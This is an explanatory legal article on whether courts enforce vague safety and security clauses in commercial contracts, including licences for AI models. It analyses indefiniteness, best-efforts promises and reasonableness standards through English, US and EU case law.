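# Can vague safety standards in commercial contracts be enforced by courts?

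## What is a vague safety clause, and what does enforcing one involve?

A vague safety clause is a contract term in which one party promises to be safe, careful or secure without fixing what that will take. Companies sign such terms when they rent cloud storage, commission wind farms or outsource the running of their buildings, and lawyers have carried the same drafting habits into contracts for artificial intelligence. Words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" are open-textured, meaning that somebody has to work out case by case whether they cover what happened. The following clause is invented, though a company that licenses an AI model to business customers could easily sign something like it:

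> Provider will maintain reasonable and appropriate safeguards, consistent with industry standards, against misuse of the Model.

Almost every important word here is open to interpretation. "Reasonable", "appropriate" and "industry standards" all require a comparison with something the clause doesn't specify, and "misuse" is undefined. The Provider has promised only to keep safeguards in place, not that nobody will misuse the Model.

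How much such a clause helps the customer depends on whether a court will treat it as an obligation, and whether that obligation requires the Provider to do anything it would not do anyway. People often confuse these two questions. A company can have a binding duty to maintain reasonable safeguards and meet it without changing anything, which leaves the customer with a right of little value. Conversely, a sentence recording the parties' hope of agreeing a six-week testing programme describes demanding conduct but does not bind either party.

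### The common wordings

Drafters draw on a small stock of phrases, which fall roughly into five families. They differ in how much risk the promisor takes on.

A promise of reasonable care concerns competence and effort. In December 2006, the energy group E.ON contracted with the Danish firm MT Højgaard for the foundations of two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland. According to Keating Chambers' case note *Fitness for Purpose* (2017), the contract included a typical clause of this kind, which required the contractor to work with the due care and diligence expected of appropriately qualified professionals.

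The phrase "appropriate measures" shifts the focus from the person to the precautions. The closest real example to the specimen clause is in the standard customer agreement for Amazon's cloud business, where AWS (2026) promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". The words "designed to help" make this a modest promise. The same agreement makes customers responsible for configuring the services properly, supplies everything "as is", and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure.

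Industry standard clauses compare the promisor with its peers. AWS offers reasonable security when it sells cloud services, but its security policy for outside suppliers of professional services requires safeguards "consistent with current industry standards", plus anything else AWS specifies based on how sensitive the information is. Engineering and public-sector drafters tend to write "good industry practice" instead and define it, but their definitions vary. The Robin Rigg contract required the skill that can "ordinarily and reasonably be expected from a fully skilled contractor" doing similar work, in line with recognised international standards. The Government Commercial Agency's *Standard 'Boilerplate' Amendments* (2025), which British public bodies can add to facilities management contracts, require what one would expect from "a leading company" in the sector, so an average firm that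 met the Robin Rigg definition could still fall short.

A promise of reasonable efforts is a promise to try. In an older customer agreement on file with the US securities regulator, AWS promised to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep supporting the previous version of a programming interface for 12 months after changing it, except where doing so would be, among other things, "economically or technically burdensome". With that exception, it is hard to picture the clause requiring AWS to do something it strongly preferred not to do.

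Fitness for purpose is at the other end of the range, because the promisor is liable if the result is not achieved, however careful it was. At Robin Rigg, the contractor had to deliver works "fit for its purpose", and the contract tied that purpose to E.ON's technical requirements, including that the foundation design should ensure a lifetime of 20 years. The contractor followed J101, an international design standard for offshore wind turbines, but one value in a J101 formula for the strength of the grouted joints was wrong by a factor of about ten. The joints began to fail in April 2010, little more than a year after completion. In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the contractor liable, although it had used due care and complied with the standard. The repairs cost €26.25 million.

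*Through the Rude Wind's Wild Lament*, a Mondaq article on offshore construction disputes, ranks these wordings from reasonable skill and care, through good industry practice, up to a warranty of fitness. The ranking is useful but approximate. The Robin Rigg contract had several of these standards in a single clause, and how demanding a fitness warranty is depends on the stated purpose. If E.ON had not specified the 20 years, the parties would have had to argue about what the foundations were for.

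Sellers resist warranties at the top of the scale. *A fitness for purpose obligation has been ratified by the highest court*, a comment in the construction trade magazine *Building*, reports that advisers often tell negotiators to avoid such warranties in case insurance does not cover them, which could leave the buyer with defective works and nobody able to pay for them. Standard agreements for AI products also frequently disclaim any warranty of accuracy or fitness, according to the technology lawyer Shelkey (2026) in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*. A safety promise from an AI company is therefore likely to fall in the middle of the scale or below, as the specimen clause does.

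### Rules and standards

A rule such as "Test every new model for six weeks before release" fixes the required conduct in advance, while a standard such as "Test every new model adequately" leaves someone to judge the conduct afterwards. Every part of the specimen clause is a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards and when those costs arise. Rules cost more to write. Standards cost more later, both for the people who must guess how to comply and for the judge who must apply them to past events. When people can find out at low cost what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect that rule than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. This matters for safety because the promise is meant to change what the Provider does before anything goes wrong, and under a standard the Provider acts on its lawyers' guess about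 how a court will later rule.

Rules have a weakness too, because they cover too much or too little. Six weeks may be far too long for a minor update and far too short for a model with a new and dangerous ability. A rule may also be wrong, as the figure in J101 was, and then everyone who follows it makes the same mistake.

The AWS agreement contains both precise and vague terms. AWS must give at least 12 months' notice before discontinuing a material function that customers are using, and 90 days' notice of adverse changes to service levels. The standard for security is "reasonable and appropriate", which is harder to measure than a notice period.

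Out-Law's *How to describe 'appropriate' security in a contract*, an editorial by Struan Robertson for the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, argues that the phrase "appropriate technical and organisational measures" is not good enough between two companies that know what they are buying. Robertson compares it to a price of "quite a lot of money", which nobody would agree to. The phrase came into contracts from British data protection law, which has to cover countless situations. He says the parties to a contract know what data they have and where it is going, so they should write a security plan that runs to several pages.

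The argument is strong for a data centre, whose hazards are familiar enough to list: natural disasters, lost backups, careless subcontractors. It is weaker for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, because neither party can list in advance the ways people will try to misuse it. Some of the vagueness in terms for these models comes from that uncertainty, and some comes from failure to agree or reluctance to spend the money. Shelkey sees more buyers obtaining performance benchmarks and accuracy thresholds in AI deals, and remarks that the thresholds take a lot of time to create, which illustrates Kaplow's point about the cost of rules.

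### The steps of a claim

Suppose a bank licenses the Model under the specimen clause to answer customers' questions. Fraudsters manipulate the Model into revealing account details, and the bank compensates the customers, then sues the Provider.

Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (2025), the bank must prove that a contract existed and that the bank did all, or substantially all, of the significant things the contract required of it. It must also prove that the Provider failed to do something the contract required, that the bank was harmed, and that the breach was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The Massachusetts model instruction, *Overview of Elements* (2024), reduces these to four elements, and the appeal decision in *Marinaccio v Town of Clarence* (New York State Courts) lists much the same four. English claimants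 must prove essentially the same things.

A court first asks whether the term is binding. In Massachusetts, the parties must have agreed on the material terms and intended to be bound. Two companies that have signed a licence and exchanged money for a year will rarely fail that test for the contract as a whole, but a court may still decline to enforce a particular clause if its words are too uncertain to apply, a doctrine called indefiniteness. If the licence required the bank to control who could access the Model and the bank failed to do so, the Provider may also argue at this stage that the bank's breach released it from its own obligation. In California, that argument works only if the bank's breach was material and the two obligations depend on each other.

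The judge then has to decide what the clause means. English judges look for the objective meaning of the parties' language, so they do not treat "appropriate" as the subjective test Robertson worries about, with each side holding to its own view. In the UK Supreme Court's *Wood v. Capita Insurance Service Limited* (2017), Lord Hodge said that judges find this meaning by reading the contract as a whole, and give more or less weight to the background depending on how formal and well drafted the document is. The background means facts known to both sides when they signed, and excludes their earlier negotiations. He also told judges to remember that a provision may be a compromise, or that the negotiators "were not able to agree more precise terms", and that one side may have agreed to something that turned out badly for it. The bank therefore cannot count on a judge to supply the strict clause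 that it failed to negotiate. The judge will still have to choose what conduct to compare the Provider's safeguards with, whether the Provider's own habits or those of similar firms.

The bank's main difficulty in enforcing the specimen clause will be proving breach. The bank bears the burden of proof, although the civil standard is low. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, an instruction for federal juries in the western United States, defines it as "more probably true than not true"; English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. A successful fraud shows that the safeguards failed on one occasion, but the Provider never promised that they wouldn't. The bank must show that they fell below what was reasonable, appropriate and consistent with industry standards, and most of the evidence for that (test results, internal warnings, decisions to postpone a fix) will be in the Provider's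 files. If the clause instead required the safeguards to be fit for a stated purpose, the failure itself would be most of the proof the bank needed.

The bank must then prove loss and causation. In California, a "substantial factor" is something more than slight, trivial, negligible or theoretical. This sounds generous to claimants, but the Provider can still argue that these fraudsters would have got past any reasonable safeguard, so its shortcomings made no difference. On the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-303. Breach of Contract* (2024), a verdict form for cases where the contract's existence is also disputed, jurors answer the questions in order and stop when a necessary answer is "no", so the Provider can defeat the claim by winning any one step.

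If the bank wins, the usual remedy is damages, within any limits the contract sets. A court can also order improvements to the safeguards, but such an order is harder to get.

Often no judge or jury will hear these disputes. For customers who contract with its main US company, AWS sends disputes to binding arbitration, a private hearing before a decision-maker whose award courts will review only on limited grounds. The arbitrator must follow the agreement as a court would and can award the same relief. In Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), 87% of 2,402 respondents chose arbitration for cross-border disputes, and the vast majority favoured keeping proceedings confidential. People who fill in a survey about arbitration probably like it more than most, so the figure may overstate its popularity. Confidentiality is a particular problem for vague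 terms because their meaning develops as judges apply them in public, and a confidential award gives the next Provider no guidance on what "reasonable" requires.

### Contract and tort

The bank could also sue in tort, the branch of law that imposes duties on people whether or not they have agreed to them. The most relevant tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care where one party legally owes care to another. Careless performance of a contract may be both a breach and a tort, but a party can also breach a contract without being negligent. At Robin Rigg the trial judge rejected the allegation of negligence, yet the contractor still had to bear the cost of the repairs because it had promised a result. The parties had also agreed that, misconduct aside, the remedies in their contract would replace any others, so a contract can exclude tort claims as well as impose stricter duties.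 A customer whose account details leaked would have no contract with the Provider and would ordinarily have to rely on tort or legislation. For the bank, a promise of "reasonable" safeguards is close to the care that negligence law would require anyway. The main difference is that under the clause the bank need not persuade a court that the Provider owed it a duty, and it can claim purely financial losses, which are often not recoverable in negligence.

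## Can a safety clause be too vague to bind anyone?

Before the question of breach arises, the Provider's lawyers may argue that the specimen clause is too indefinite to bind their client. This argument has succeeded in some well-known cases, mostly where the parties had left something important to be agreed later. It would probably fail against the specimen clause, although small changes to the wording would give it a much better chance.

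### What counts as definite enough

American courts usually start from section 33 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a 1981 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. The Restatement is not legislation, but courts often adopt its wording. Section 33 requires a contract's terms to be certain enough for a court to decide whether someone has broken the contract and to give an appropriate remedy. Terms left open may also be evidence that the parties did not yet intend to be bound.

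In *Cobble Hill v. Henry & Warren* (1989), Judge Kaye of the New York Court of Appeals explained the purposes of requiring definite terms. A court that cannot tell what the parties agreed cannot know whether anyone has breached the contract, or what to award. This matters most when the claimant wants specific performance, an order to carry out the promise. The requirement also stops courts from imposing contracts on people who were still negotiating. But Kaye added that almost every agreement is indefinite to some degree, and that ignoring a promise as meaningless is "at best a last resort". The Commercial Division Blog (2023) reported a ruling in which a New York judge applied the same rule.

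The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has enacted in some form, is more lenient about sales of goods. Section 2-204(3) (New York State Senate, *Formation in General*) preserves a contract with open terms if the parties intended to make a contract and there is "a reasonably certain basis for giving ...". The drafters wanted to uphold as many contracts as possible, according to *The UCC Approach* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016). A licence to use an AI model over the internet is probably not a sale of goods, so the bank could cite the section only by analogy, much as Judge Kaye did in *Cobble Hill*, a case about land.

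English law has no equivalent text. Judges there ask whether they can give the words a practical meaning, and they are reluctant to decide that they cannot once two businesses have signed a contract and started to perform it.

The section 33 test is easier for the bank to meet than it first appears, because the bank wants money for only one fraud. The court can decide whether the safeguards in place on the day of the fraud fell short of what was reasonable without listing everything the clause would require for every future model.

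### Agreements to agree

The best-known English case of a contract failing for vagueness is *Scammell (G.) & Nephew Ltd v Ouston (H. C. & J. G.)* (1940). The Oustons ordered a van from G. Scammell & Nephew, with the balance of the price payable "on hire-purchase terms" over two years. Under hire purchase, a customer hires the goods, pays in instalments and becomes the owner at the end. Scammell refused to supply the van and the Oustons sued. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that there was no contract, because hire-purchase agreements varied widely and the parties had neither settled the terms of theirs nor discussed who would provide the finance. One of the Oustons testified that he had expected the agreement to be with a finance company, United Dominions, and not with Scammell.

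The New York Court of Appeals reached a similar result in 1981 in *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher*, which Open Casebook's *Indefiniteness* reprints. A shop lease let the tenant renew for five years "at annual rentals to be agreed upon". The rent had risen to $650 a month by the final year of the original term. The landlord demanded $900 for the renewal, while the tenant's appraiser put the market rent at $545.41. The intermediate appeal court would have let a trial judge set a reasonable rent, but the Court of Appeals refused. Judge Fuchsberg found no sign in the lease that either side had agreed to accept a rent set by a judge, an arbitrator or anyone else, so a court that set the rent would be writing the bargain itself.

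Fuchsberg also wrote that the clause would have been enforceable if the lease had contained a method for calculating the rent, or had tied it to something outside the parties' control, such as a consumer price index. Judge Jasen, dissenting in part, thought that a tenant entitled to renew should not lose the premises because the lease did not state the new rent, and would have let a court set a reasonable one.

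A clause needs very little extra wording to avoid this result. In the New York case *Northrup v. Hushard* (Cetient), the renewal rent was to be a "reasonable market value price", and the court enforced the option because there were several objective ways to work out that price. Leaving a term out can also be safer than promising to agree on it later. In *Subcarrier Communications, Inc. v Satra Realty, LLC* (New York Courts), the court said it would have struck down a renewal option that left the rent to future agreement, but it distinguished the lease before it, which did not mention a renewal rent.

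The word "reasonable" therefore helps make the specimen clause enforceable, because a court can apply it without any further consent from the Provider, even though people tend to think of it as the vaguest word in the sentence. If the clause instead called for "safeguards to be agreed between the parties" and the parties never agreed any, the bank would be in the same position as the tenant in *Joseph Martin*.

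A promise to negotiate the safeguards in good faith would not help much in England either. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business had agreed to deal only with the Walfords, then sold to someone else. The House of Lords refused to enforce any duty to carry on negotiating. Lord Ackner reasoned that negotiators are entitled to pursue their own interests, including by walking away, and that a court has no way to tell whether a party had a proper reason for doing so. A clause such as "the parties will negotiate in good faith a testing protocol for each new model" faces the same objection. It requires the Provider only to negotiate, and a court cannot say what protocol the negotiations would have produced.

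### Standards from outside the contract

Courts are much more willing to enforce a vague term when the parties have pointed to a standard, even a loose one. In *Hillas v Arcos* (1932), an English timber importer had bought Russian softwood "of fair specification" for the 1930 season, with an option on a far larger quantity for 1931. The option did not describe the timber, and the seller argued that it was only an agreement to make another contract. The House of Lords disagreed, reading "fair specification" into the option and holding that a court could work out a fair assortment of kinds and sizes. The price was clear enough because the option gave the buyer a discount on an official price list. Both sides knew the trade and had already dealt with each other for a season on similar terms.

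*Cobble Hill* was a harder case, because the outside standard did not quite fit. Eugene Hollander, a New York nursing home operator facing criminal sentences, had to leave the business. In 1976 his company leased one of its homes to a non-profit corporation, with an option to buy at a price determined by the state's Department of Health "in accordance with the Public Health Law and all applicable rules and regulations". The Department later set the price at $3,046,352. Hollander's company refused to sell, arguing first that the price bore no relation to market value, and then that the option was void because no regulation set a method for pricing a sale.

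Two lower courts accepted this point about the regulations, but the Court of Appeals unanimously reversed them and ordered the sale. Kaye held that the parties had trusted the Department to apply whichever of its rules suited the task, and the Department had shown it could do so by adapting its rules for reimbursing nursing homes' costs. Declaring the promise meaningless would have let the company "walk away with its property after enjoying the benefits of the bargain".

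A safety clause could use the same device by requiring the safeguards that a named testing organisation specifies. On the reasoning in *Cobble Hill*, the clause could bind the Provider even if the organisation had to adapt rules written for something else. However, the organisation might never specify any safeguards. When the price in a sale of goods is left to be set in a similar way and never is, the Uniform Commercial Code substitutes a reasonable price, unless the parties meant to be bound only if a price was set. Someone drafting a safety clause would be wise to include a similar fallback.

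The closest match to "consistent with industry standards" comes from investment banking. Fiserv, a financial technology company, hired the bank Cowen to advise on a possible takeover of CashEdge. Under the engagement letter, the parties would "work in good faith to determine" a fee "consistent with investment banking industry practice" for comparable transactions. Fiserv later completed the takeover with a different adviser, and Cowen billed Fiserv $4.65 million, 1% of the price.

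In *Cowen & Co., LLC v Fiserv, Inc* (2016), the Appellate Division, First Department, a New York appeal court, held that the fee was definite enough to enforce. Surveys of published fees showed an average of 0.95% on deals worth between $300 million and $500 million, and witnesses from banking and academia confirmed that banks and their clients normally use such surveys. Fiserv had received the surveys during the engagement without objecting to them. The promise to work in good faith would have been weak without the benchmark the parties had attached to it. The ruling meant that Fiserv could not dispose of the claim without a trial, but it did not establish that 1% was the correct fee.

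Federal judges in the Southern District of New York have taken a different view from the First Department, rejecting fees set by commercial practice as "agreements to agree", according to the law firm McCarter & English (2022). The firm attributes the difference to how far judges will let parties postpone a material term. Fiserv had relied on two of the federal decisions, from 1993 and 2009, but the First Department replied that they did not bind it.

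It also matters whether the industry standard appears in the contract. In another New York case, described by the Commercial Division Blog, an agreement listed categories of pay without the amounts. The plaintiff argued that industry standards and some of the defendant's emails could supply them, but the judge disagreed. A court will look for a method within the contract, but will not necessarily supply one from outside it.

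The specimen clause expressly refers to industry standards, so *Cowen* supports it. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a witness can look up a fee in a survey, but there may be no settled practice for preventing the misuse of a new kind of AI model. If there isn't, the Provider will argue that this part of the clause refers to nothing.

### Cutting out a meaningless phrase

A court can find part of a clause too vague to enforce and still uphold the rest. In *Nicolene v Simmonds* (1953), a seller agreed to supply 3,000 tons of steel bars and wrote that he assumed "the usual conditions of acceptance" applied, but there were no usual conditions. When he failed to deliver, he argued that this uncertainty meant there had never been a contract. The English Court of Appeal ignored the phrase and enforced the sale, a technique called severance. Lord Justice Denning explained that there may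 be no contract if the parties have yet to agree on an important term, but that a court can ignore a meaningless one. Otherwise, he warned, anyone who wanted to escape a contract would search it for a meaningless phrase.

Severance preserves the rest of the contract, but it can leave the customer without a protection it needs. Suppose the bank's licence said only that "the usual AI safety conditions apply", and no usual conditions existed. The court could strike out the sentence and leave the licence in force, so the bank would still owe its fees but would have no safety promise. The specimen clause is better protected because its phrases overlap, though lawyers often criticise such strings of near-synonyms as padding. If a judge struck out "consistent with industry standards", the Provider would still have to maintain reasonable and appropriate safeguards.

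### Promises to try

Many safety terms promise only "reasonable efforts" (in England, "reasonable endeavours"), and courts have disagreed about whether such promises can be enforced. In *Kraftco v Kolbus* (1971), an Illinois appeal court held that a bare promise of "best efforts" was too indefinite. In *Bloor v Falstaff* (1979), a federal appeal court in New York enforced a best-efforts promise. Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brands, agreeing to pay royalties on sales and to use its best efforts to keep sales volume high. It then cut back its marketing to improve profits, and Ballantine's sales collapsed. The court held that Falstaff could not put its own profits first regardless of the effect on Ballantine's sales, though it did not have to ruin itself to support the brands.

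The English judges in *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012) disagreed about the same problem. According to HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012), the low-cost airline Jet2 and the airport signed a 15-year letter agreement in 2005. They promised to "use their best endeavours to promote" Jet2's services, and the airport also promised "all reasonable endeavours to provide a cost base" that would help keep fares low. The agreement did not mention opening hours. For over four years the airport handled Jet2 flights before 7 am and after 9 pm, outside its normal hours. In October 2010, concerned about the cost, it gave seven days' notice that it would stop.

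Two of the three judges held that the airport had broken a binding promise. Lord Justice Moore-Bick distinguished a clause too uncertain to create an obligation from one whose limits are hard to define in advance but to which a court can give practical content. He put the promise to promote an airline's business in the second group, and said it required the airport to do what it reasonably could to help that business grow. Macfarlanes' *Using your best endeavours* quotes his admission that it may be hard to decide in a particular case whether someone has breached such a promise, but he did not think this made the promise unenforceable. He called the airport's other promise, about the cost base, "too opaque" to interpret with any confidence, though the court did not have to decide what it meant.

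Lord Justice Lewison dissented. He thought it wrong to start from the dispute that had arisen, because a court should also consider what else the clause might cover. In his view, the promise was too open-ended for a judge to recognise its limits, and the trial judge had written a term about opening hours that the parties never agreed. A lawyer for the Provider would make the same point about safeguards. A court can easily decide that leaving account details unprotected is unreasonable, but it is much harder to say where a general duty to prevent misuse stops. However, the bank's claim does not depend on finding that limit. The problem would be more serious if the bank wanted a ruling on the Provider's duties for the next decade. The trial judge in *Jet2* refused to make a ruling on the airport's future duties, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him.

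Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours* reads the decision as meaning that such promises are usually enforceable, unless the object is too vague or the parties have provided no criteria for judging the efforts. Defendants have tried to use the second exception as a general way out of these promises. In the High Court's *Astor Management AG & Anor v Atalaya Mining Plc & Ors* (2017), the buyers of an interest in a Spanish copper mine had promised to use all reasonable endeavours to obtain a loan and restart mining, and €43.8 million of the price depended on their obtaining the loan. They argued that there were no objective criteria for judging whether they had tried hard enough. Mr Justice Leggatt rejected this argument, saying in a passage quoted in Rosling King's *Commercial Update* (2017) that a court's job is to give effect to what the parties agreed and "not to throw its hands in the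 air" because they had made the task difficult.

The UK Supreme Court's *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024) is the most authoritative recent discussion of certainty in these clauses. MUR, a shipowner, was entitled under its contract to payment in US dollars. When American sanctions on the parent company of its customer, RTI, threatened to delay the payments, MUR suspended its services. The contract allowed this only if MUR could not overcome the problem by "reasonable endeavors". RTI argued that MUR could have done so by accepting euros, with RTI bearing the conversion costs. The court unanimously held that MUR did not have to accept a payment different from the one in the contract.

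One of its reasons was certainty, because RTI's approach would have required businesses to work out, often at short notice, whether an alternative caused them any detriment and served the same purpose as the original term. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows acknowledged that "reasonable endeavours" always involves an evaluative judgment and some uncertainty. They found this tolerable because the judgment was about how to achieve a fixed result, payment in dollars. Nobody in the case argued that the phrase was too vague to enforce, so the decision supports the bank only indirectly. It does suggest that the specimen clause is weakest where it requires the Provider to take reasonable steps against "misuse", which it doesn't define. The parties could define the term by referring to the Provider's usage policy, the list of prohibited uses that many AI developers impose on their customers, so that a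 court would have to judge only whether the steps were reasonable.

### Promises that leave the choice to the promisor

A clause can also fail to bind when its words are clear. "Provider will maintain safeguards if it wishes" is definite, but it is an illusory promise because the Provider can choose not to perform. Section 77 of the Restatement treats this as a problem of consideration, the thing of value that each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A promise that leaves a party free to choose between alternatives counts as consideration only if each alternative would be consideration on its own, and doing nothing normally would not be.

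Courts look for limits on a party's discretion before they find a promise illusory. Hollander's company also argued that its price term was illusory, and lost because the discretion belonged to a government department that had to apply suitable rules. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller with the right to fix the price must fix it in good faith. Similarly, "safeguards that Provider considers appropriate" probably obliges the Provider at least to consider the matter honestly, though an honest company with low standards could comply easily. Even the older AWS promise of commercially reasonable efforts has a limit, because a court could examine whether the burden that AWS relied on was real.

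The bank's licence as a whole would not be illusory, because the Provider has to supply the Model in return for the fees. But the safety sentence could impose no obligation even while the rest of the licence remains in force. The words "will maintain" and "reasonable" protect the specimen clause from this, since they leave the final judgment to someone other than the Provider. A later clause letting the Provider change or withdraw any safeguard "at its sole discretion" could undo that protection. Such a clause would probably be in the general terms, far from the safety promise.

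## How do courts decide whether safety measures were reasonable or appropriate?

If the judge accepts that the specimen clause binds the Provider, the bank must then show that the safeguards were not "reasonable and appropriate". Data security litigation is the best guide to how that argument would go, since judges in those cases have looked closely at passwords, fraud alerts and hacked databases. Most of the cases arose under statutes, so a judge interpreting a contract could follow their reasoning but would not have to.

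### The factors in the payments statute

The most developed American test is in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers electronic payments by businesses. When a thief sends a bank a payment order in a customer's name, the bank normally bears the loss. It can pass the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. The current New York text of section 4A-202, the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, lists what a judge must consider in deciding whether a procedure was commercially reasonable:

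- the wishes the customer expressed to the bank
- the customer's circumstances, as far as the bank knew them, including the size, type and frequency of its usual payment orders
- any alternative procedures the bank offered
- the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use

Only the last of these factors concerns the rest of the industry, while the others depend on the two parties and their dealings. Commercial reasonableness is a question of law, so a judge decides it, not a jury, and the parties generally cannot contract out of the section. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses another and agrees on the record to be bound by orders that pass it, the law treats the chosen procedure as reasonable too. New York amended the section in June 2026, but the earlier wording on Counsel Stack lists the same factors.

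Under the official comment to Article 4A, a security procedure has to be reasonable for the particular customer and bank, but it need not be the best available. The drafters described this as a lower standard. They wanted banks to take sensible precautions without becoming insurers against fraud.

### The thefts from Patco

Patco, a small property developer and contractor in Sanford, Maine, used Ocean Bank's online service mainly to pay its staff. It paid them on Fridays, from computers in its own office, and the largest payment had been $36,634.74. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions sent six payment orders totalling $588,851.26 from Patco's account. Ocean Bank blocked or recovered some of the money, but Patco still lost $345,444.43.

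In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine, rejected a trial judge's ruling that the bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable. It was the first federal appellate decision on whether a bank is liable for customers' losses after a breach of its cyber security, according to the law firm Orrick's *First Circuit Holds Bank May Be Liable for Customer Losses from Cyber Attacks* (2012).

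Ocean Bank had bought a good system, the "Premium" package from its online banking software supplier. The system gave each login and payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000 by comparing it with the customer's habits. A score above 750 triggered "challenge questions", whose answers the customer had set up in advance. Any payment above an amount chosen by the bank also triggered them. Ocean Bank set that amount at $100,000 in August 2007 and cut it to $1 in June 2008.

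The change made Patco less safe, although it sounds like stricter security. Patco's staff now had to type their answers for every payment, which gave keylogging software, which records what people type, many more chances to capture them. And because every payment triggered the questions, a high risk score no longer led to any extra check. The security firm that did the scoring had warned as early as 2005 against relying on frequent challenge questions alone.

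The scoring worked well. Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214. The first theft, of $56,594, scored 790, and the system flagged a "very high risk" device that it did not recognise. Nobody at the bank reviewed the high scores or called Patco. The next day the thieves took $115,620.26, about three times Patco's largest payroll payment. Patco found out six days after the first theft, when one of its principals received a routine notice from the bank, posted to his home, that some payments had been returned because the thieves' account numbers were invalid.

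Chief Judge Lynch wrote that the procedure was unreasonable because of these "collective failures taken as a whole", not because of any single failure. On that reasoning, a $1 threshold might have been acceptable if someone had been watching the scores. The bank had increased the risk of fraud, then did nothing when warned that a fraud was probably under way, although it had the means to respond. It had also imposed the $1 threshold on all its customers, although the statute required it to consider each one's circumstances. By then, many other New England banks were using tokens, which generate one-time passwords, or having staff check suspicious payments. People's United, the regional bank that owned Ocean Bank, had used tokens since at least January 2008.

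The court sent the case back to the trial judge instead of giving Patco an outright win. The trial judge had to consider whether Patco had obligations of its own, and to resolve disputes over whether the bank had told Patco about email alerts and whether keylogging had caused the thefts. The court added that the two sides might be wiser to settle.

### A customer that refused the stronger control

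In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, applied the same section and found for the bank. In March 2010, a thief stole $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for parties to property sales. A virus had given the thief an employee's login details and let the thief imitate the employee's computer.

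BancorpSouth had offered Choice dual control, which requires a second employee with a separate login to approve every transfer. Choice declined it and signed a waiver. In November 2009 Choice forwarded the bank a warning about this kind of fraud and asked whether the bank could limit transfers abroad. The bank replied that it could not block only foreign transfers and again recommended dual control. A manager at Choice wrote back that this would be "really tough" because a colleague was often in the office alone. The thief sent the money to Cyprus four months later.

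The court decided what similar banks did by using guidance that a council of US banking regulators had issued in 2005, which both sides accepted as the standard. The regulators recommended combining at least two kinds of check, and BancorpSouth did so by requiring a password and a recognised computer. But the bank's own expert acknowledged that by 2010 criminals could get past both. The court therefore counted the bank's offer of dual control in its favour, because it had kept the bank's procedures up to date.

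Choice argued that no procedure was reasonable unless a person reviewed each order for signs of fraud. The court found no such requirement in Article 4A, and a bank executive testified that this review would not be feasible for a bank with about 400,000 checking account customers. The bank's employees also did not have to notice that the memo on the stolen payment, "invoice:equipment", was odd for a company with little use for equipment. Choice bore the whole loss, and the court revived the bank's claim for legal fees under an indemnity clause in the contract.

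Although the lack of human review counted against Ocean Bank but not BancorpSouth, the decisions can be reconciled because the facts differed. Ocean Bank was already receiving alerts and ignoring them. Patco's payments were so regular that the thefts stood out, whereas Choice's transfers ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand. Most importantly, BancorpSouth had twice offered Choice a control that would very probably have stopped the theft.

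Similar facts would matter under the specimen clause. If the Provider's monitoring had flagged the fraudsters' conversations with the Model and nobody had looked, the bank could argue by analogy with Patco. If the bank had switched off a stricter filter because its customers found it annoying, the Provider would cite Choice's case. But no statute would require the judge to treat the looser setting as reasonable, so the bank's decision would be only one of the circumstances to weigh.

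### "Appropriate" measures in European law

The specimen clause also requires safeguards to be "appropriate". Robertson criticised the phrase "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which appears in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation requires such measures from controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's systems and published data on more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) in compensation for her fear that someone would misuse her data. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) how to apply the regulation. According to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), the CJEU's judgment in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*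 (2023) was the first to deal specifically with those requirements.

The judges held that a breach does not, by itself, prove that the controller's measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. They took this to mean that the regulation was intended to reduce the risk of breaches, without assuming that anyone could eliminate it. The regulation also lets controllers show that they complied, which would be pointless if every successful attack counted as a violation.

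National courts must still examine the measures closely, in two stages. They first identify the risks of the particular processing, how likely they are and how serious the consequences would be. They then assess whether the measures suit those risks, taking account of the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing. The controller has some discretion, but the court must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and how much security they gave in practice, not just how the controller meant to comply. A controller with an excellent written policy could fail this test if it applied the policy poorly, much as Ocean Bank did with its premium software.

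The CJEU put the burden of proof on the controller, partly because the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what was wrong with an organisation's security. A controller does not escape liability merely because outsiders carried out the attack, but it does if it proves that any failure on its part did not cause the damage.

The burden of proof is the main reason to be careful about applying this judgment to contracts. A customer suing under the GDPR can point to the breach, and the controller must then justify its precautions. The bank has no such advantage under the specimen clause. If a contract borrows the GDPR's phrase, a judge might follow the CJEU on what "appropriate" means but leave the burden of proof with the claimant. English judges need not follow the CJEU even on the meaning, since its new rulings no longer bind them.

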